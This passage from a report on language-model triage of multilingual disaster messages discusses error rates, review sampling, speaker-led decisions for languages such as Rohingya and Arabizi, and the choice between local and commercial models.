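The agency could instead send the vague messages to a nurse. Out of 1,000 messages, the nurse would read between 160 and 240, which would take about three to four hours at a minute each. On average, four strong models labeled 85% of romanized emergencies and 79% of those in native script as either emergencies or too vague. If the nurse recognized every emergency among the vague messages, recall would rise to those levels, well above 71.5%, the best result with automatic routing. A nurse can also write back and ask where the pain is. If there are too few nurses, the agency could at least use the model's second label to decide which vague messages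 they read first.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Neither method helps someone whose emergency the model has labeled as routine. The four models mislabeled about a fifth of native-script emergencies this way, and under routing these messages are never checked again.

Khullar and colleagues accepted the "non-emergency" label as final because it was usually right, but many emergencies can still be missed this way. Suppose 1,000 messages in native script include 100 emergencies and 900 routine questions. At the average error rates, a model would label about 772 messages as non-emergencies. About 751 of those labels would be correct, a precision of 97%, but the other 21 messages would be emergencies, or about a fifth of the 100 emergencies.

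A second model can expose some of these mistakes because two models don't always make the same ones. All four models gave the same label to 68.2% of English messages, 66.5% of those in native script and 56.8% of romanized ones. If people checked every message on which the models disagreed, they would read about a third of the English and native-script messages and 43% of the romanized ones. They would still miss any emergency that all four models had dismissed.

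Keyword rules take fewer resources. They miss most requests on their own, but they are useful alongside a model because they make different errors. A rule that sends every message containing "insulin" to a person would catch the calm post about the diabetic, regardless of how its tone affected the model's output. Speakers of each dialect would have to supply the words and their common spellings.

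### Sampling the posts nobody read

During a disaster, the only way to find out what the software is missing is to read some of the posts it rejected. In the hypothetical flood, the classifier flagged 640 of the 10,000 posts in language B and missed 50 requests among the remaining 9,360. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 500 unflagged posts. They can then estimate the total missed:

estimated missed requests = requests found in the sample × 9,360 / 500

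Reviewers would find 2.7 requests on average. Each one adds about 19 to the estimate, so the estimate can vary widely by chance. The last column applies if reviewers have also read all 640 flagged posts and confirmed 150 requests.

| Requests found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated missed requests | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 18% | 19 | 89% |
| 2 | 25% | 37 | 80% |
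| 3 | 23% | 56 | 73% |
| 4 | 15% | 75 | 67% |
| 5 | 8% | 94 | 62% |

The correct figures are 50 missed requests and a recall of 75%. A team that found three requests could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the software had missed between about 12 and 160. That estimate is precise enough to detect a classifier that is failing badly in one language, but not to compare two languages whose recall differs by 10 points. Halving the uncertainty would take a sample about four times as large.

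Reading a sample of 500 rejected posts takes about 83 minutes. If reviewers have read only 300 of the flagged posts, they could read the other 340, which contain about 80 requests, in less than an hour. It is hard to justify reading rejected posts for an estimate while the people who sent those requests are waiting. A team could take a small sample each day and combine the results, or take a larger one when the queue is short.

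Reviewers could also take half of the sample from the roughly 1,000 posts that scored just below the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, these posts contain about 30 of the 50 missed requests, so reviewers would find about eight people instead of three. But the estimate would hardly improve, because it would still depend on the few requests scattered among the other 8,350 posts.

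A team needs a separate sample for each language, and each sample should include posts that earlier filters discarded. If a filter tags an Arabizi post as French and drops it, the post will never appear among the classifier's rejects.

### What only speakers can decide

Some choices have to be made before any test. *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, a 2026 CLEAR Global paper by Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues, discusses these choices for Rohingya, which has between 1.8 and 2.8 million speakers. The paper focuses on voice technology, which could reach people who cannot write a message.

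Developers have to decide which language variety a system will serve, because good test results in one variety may not carry over to a related one. The Economist's *How language problems bedevil the response to crises* describes Rohingya and Chittagonian, a language of southeastern Bangladesh, as related but not identical. Chittagonian health terms come from Bengali and English, while educated Rohingya take theirs from Burmese. Chittagonian speakers are easier to hire because Bangladesh restricts the employment of Rohingya refugees, as CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023) notes. If an agency tested a speech tool mainly on its Bangladeshi staff, the tool could score well and still fail when a Rohingya refugee describes an illness.

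Most Rohingya, especially women, have had little contact with the Burmese terms. According to the Economist, women have developed their own health vocabulary. They avoid *haiz*, the word for menstruation, and say *gusol* instead. If the test recordings come mostly from educated men, the results won't show whether the software understands these words.

Rohingya has no widely used script, so somebody also has to decide how the software will write down what people say. This complicates testing, because the standard measure of speech recognition assumes that every word has one correct spelling:

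word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct version

If two speakers spell a word differently, a program that follows one speaker's spelling will be wrong by the other's. Arabizi has the same problem. Kemp and colleagues ask what should count as a correct transcription in such cases but do not answer the question.

They also ask who should decide which errors matter most. Word error rate treats all words alike, so losing "please" counts as much as losing "not". For triage, it would make sense to have speakers mark the words that would change what a rescuer does, such as place names, numbers of people and negations, and to report errors on those words separately.

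Kemp and colleagues ask how a community's limited time is best used. For triage, the test set should probably come first, because without one nobody can tell whether more training data has helped. Speakers may also decide that a tool is unsuitable. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) recommends finding out where people do not want language technology.

Even informal checks by speakers of a language can reveal serious failures. For Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, linguists tried several models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. Rebaz, who tested Sorani Kurdish, found that every model's answers were less accurate and informative than in English, and that some were complete nonsense. This is one linguist's account and gives no error rate, but it is reason enough for an agency not to use those models in Sorani without much more testing.

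### Commercial or open-weight models

The dialogue-game study showed that commercial models are the safer choice for accuracy in languages with little data. In better-supported languages, a model's size may matter more than who runs it. In the Indian study, three large open-weight models (Qwen3-80B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) were in the same top group as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen2.5-7B and Sarvam-M scored 10 to 15 points lower, and Mixtral did much worse still.

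Size also determines the hardware an agency needs. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, a common compressed format, the memory for the parameters alone is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × 4 / 8

A 7-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory and can run on a laptop. Qwen3-80B needs 40, which calls for a workstation, and DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336. An agency that wants to work offline in the field will therefore probably have to use a weaker model. A field office that records people's requests in a camp without a network has to work offline. A team sorting public posts does not, because the posts are already online and the team can work from another country with a good connection.

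Privacy is a stronger argument for running a model locally. A rescue request may contain a name, an address and a medical condition, and a refugee in hiding could be in danger if the wrong person learned the address. A contract can limit what a company does with messages, but the agency has to rely on the company to comply.

An open-weight model also stays the same until the agency replaces it, so old test results remain valid. Commercial services can change without notice, as Google's Somali translations did, and their filters can block harmless text. An agency that relies on a commercial service should regularly rerun a small test in each language and keep a local model as a backup. It can also fine-tune the local model if it has enough labeled messages.

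### What aid groups and AI companies do now

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organization, tested an AI assistant for Signpost, its service that answers people's questions about shelter, medical care and legal rights. Signpost has reached 20 million people. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026) describes the trial. Staff ran the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya without letting it answer clients directly. Moderators and protection officers judged whether each answer was safe, centered on the client's needs and suitable for someone who had been through trauma.

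The share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because nearly a quarter of answers still failed, a person checked every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. Unlike selective routing, the IRC's rule held back questions because of what was at stake, regardless of the model's confidence, so it also protects against mistakes made with high confidence. Sensitive questions still have to be identified, however, and software that does this may fail more often in some languages.

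Answering questions is a different task from ranking rescue requests, and people can't check every post when millions arrive. The 77% is also a single figure for all four countries. Cisco, one of Signpost's funders, says in *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) that Signpost works in 12 languages. If the assistant passed 85% of the time in most languages but 50% in one, readers might not be able to tell from the average.

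Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India in February 2026, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The Sunday Guardian reports that under one of the two commitments, the companies will work together on evaluating their systems across languages and cultures, and develop tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages and regions.

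Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, credit years of research and advocacy for this commitment but note that it is nonbinding. If the companies keep it, agencies will have a better idea of which models to try first. They still won't be able to tell from a general benchmark how many flood reports in Lebanese Arabic a model will miss.

### The case for hiring linguists instead

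Rahimi argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) that the American and British militaries should recruit linguists instead of relying on AI translation. Rahimi writes that models repeat the biases of their training data, invent content when given unfamiliar input and lack data for many languages. People can correct the output, but a sentence may need as many as three corrections, and making them takes too long for a military campaign. Speech recognition is less accurate with unfamiliar accents, and software misses gestures and courtesies that a trained linguist would understand.

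Part of this case is out of date or does not apply to triage. Rahimi uses Swahili as an example of a language with too little data, but the strongest models now answer Swahili exam questions and translate Swahili into English well. Some of the evidence comes from the Bosnian War and from a phrase translator that US troops used in Iraq, long before current models. The argument about corrections matters less in triage, because a reviewer does not need a polished translation to see that a family is trapped.

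The points about speech and culture are more persuasive. People in danger may shout, cry or describe an illness indirectly, and none of the tests of Arabic in Latin letters or Arabic script measures how well software handles this. Rahimi also cites the head of the Israeli military intelligence language school, who concluded from the war in Gaza that it had been wrong to think technology could replace people in language work. An aid agency that replaces its interpreters with a classifier could make the same mistake.

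But Rahimi concedes that AI beats people on quantity, speed and cost, and quantity is the main reason for using software in triage. At ten seconds each, the 94 million tweets from the month after the 2023 earthquakes would have taken about 261,000 hours to read. More than 360 people who knew the languages involved would have had to read day and night for the entire month.
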